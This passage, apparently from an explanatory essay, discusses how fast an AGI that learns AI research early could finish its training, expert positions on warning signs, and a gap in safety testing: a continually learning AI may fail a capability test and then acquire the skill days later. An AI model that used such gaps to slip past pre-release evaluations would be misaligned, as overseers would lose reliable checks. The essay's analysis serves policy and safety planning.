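How much warning a long learning period gives depends on whether the AGI learns AI research early. In the example that began in 2030, the AGI learns AI research in six months and has 4.5 years of other learning left at its original pace. If that pace then doubles every six months, and none of the learning requires a fixed wait, the AGI finishes the rest by the end of 2031. A government that had planned for five years of partly trained AI workers would have less than two.

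If half of the remaining 4.5 years were fixed waiting that came last, the AGI would finish in late 2033. Society would have almost two more years before AI could do every job, but still only six months before the feedback loop began. A far more capable AI might exist long before the AGI had finished waiting for slow feedback, such as an accountant's quarterly results.

The four positions also imply different warning signs. If Patel is right, the first sign should be a faulty product that learns on the job. If Reed is right, AI companies will need other organisations' data, and the firms and governments that hold it will have more bargaining power than they realise. Reed suggests that policy has concentrated too much on what AI companies do internally. People who expect automated research first would reply that governments need to watch that internal use.

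Byrnes expects very little warning, and his reasons also raise a problem for safety testing. An AI that keeps learning might fail a test on Monday because it doesn't understand the subject, then understand it by Friday. A test before release would have to measure both whether the AI has a dangerous skill and how quickly it could learn one. Byrnes thinks developers could choose to go slowly, but that in practice this would add months at best.

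Even someone who doubts Byrnes can't rule out a short learning period. In the accountancy simulation, about one result in ten was below six weeks. The simulation included no acceleration and did not count any job skills that developers might teach before an AGI exists.
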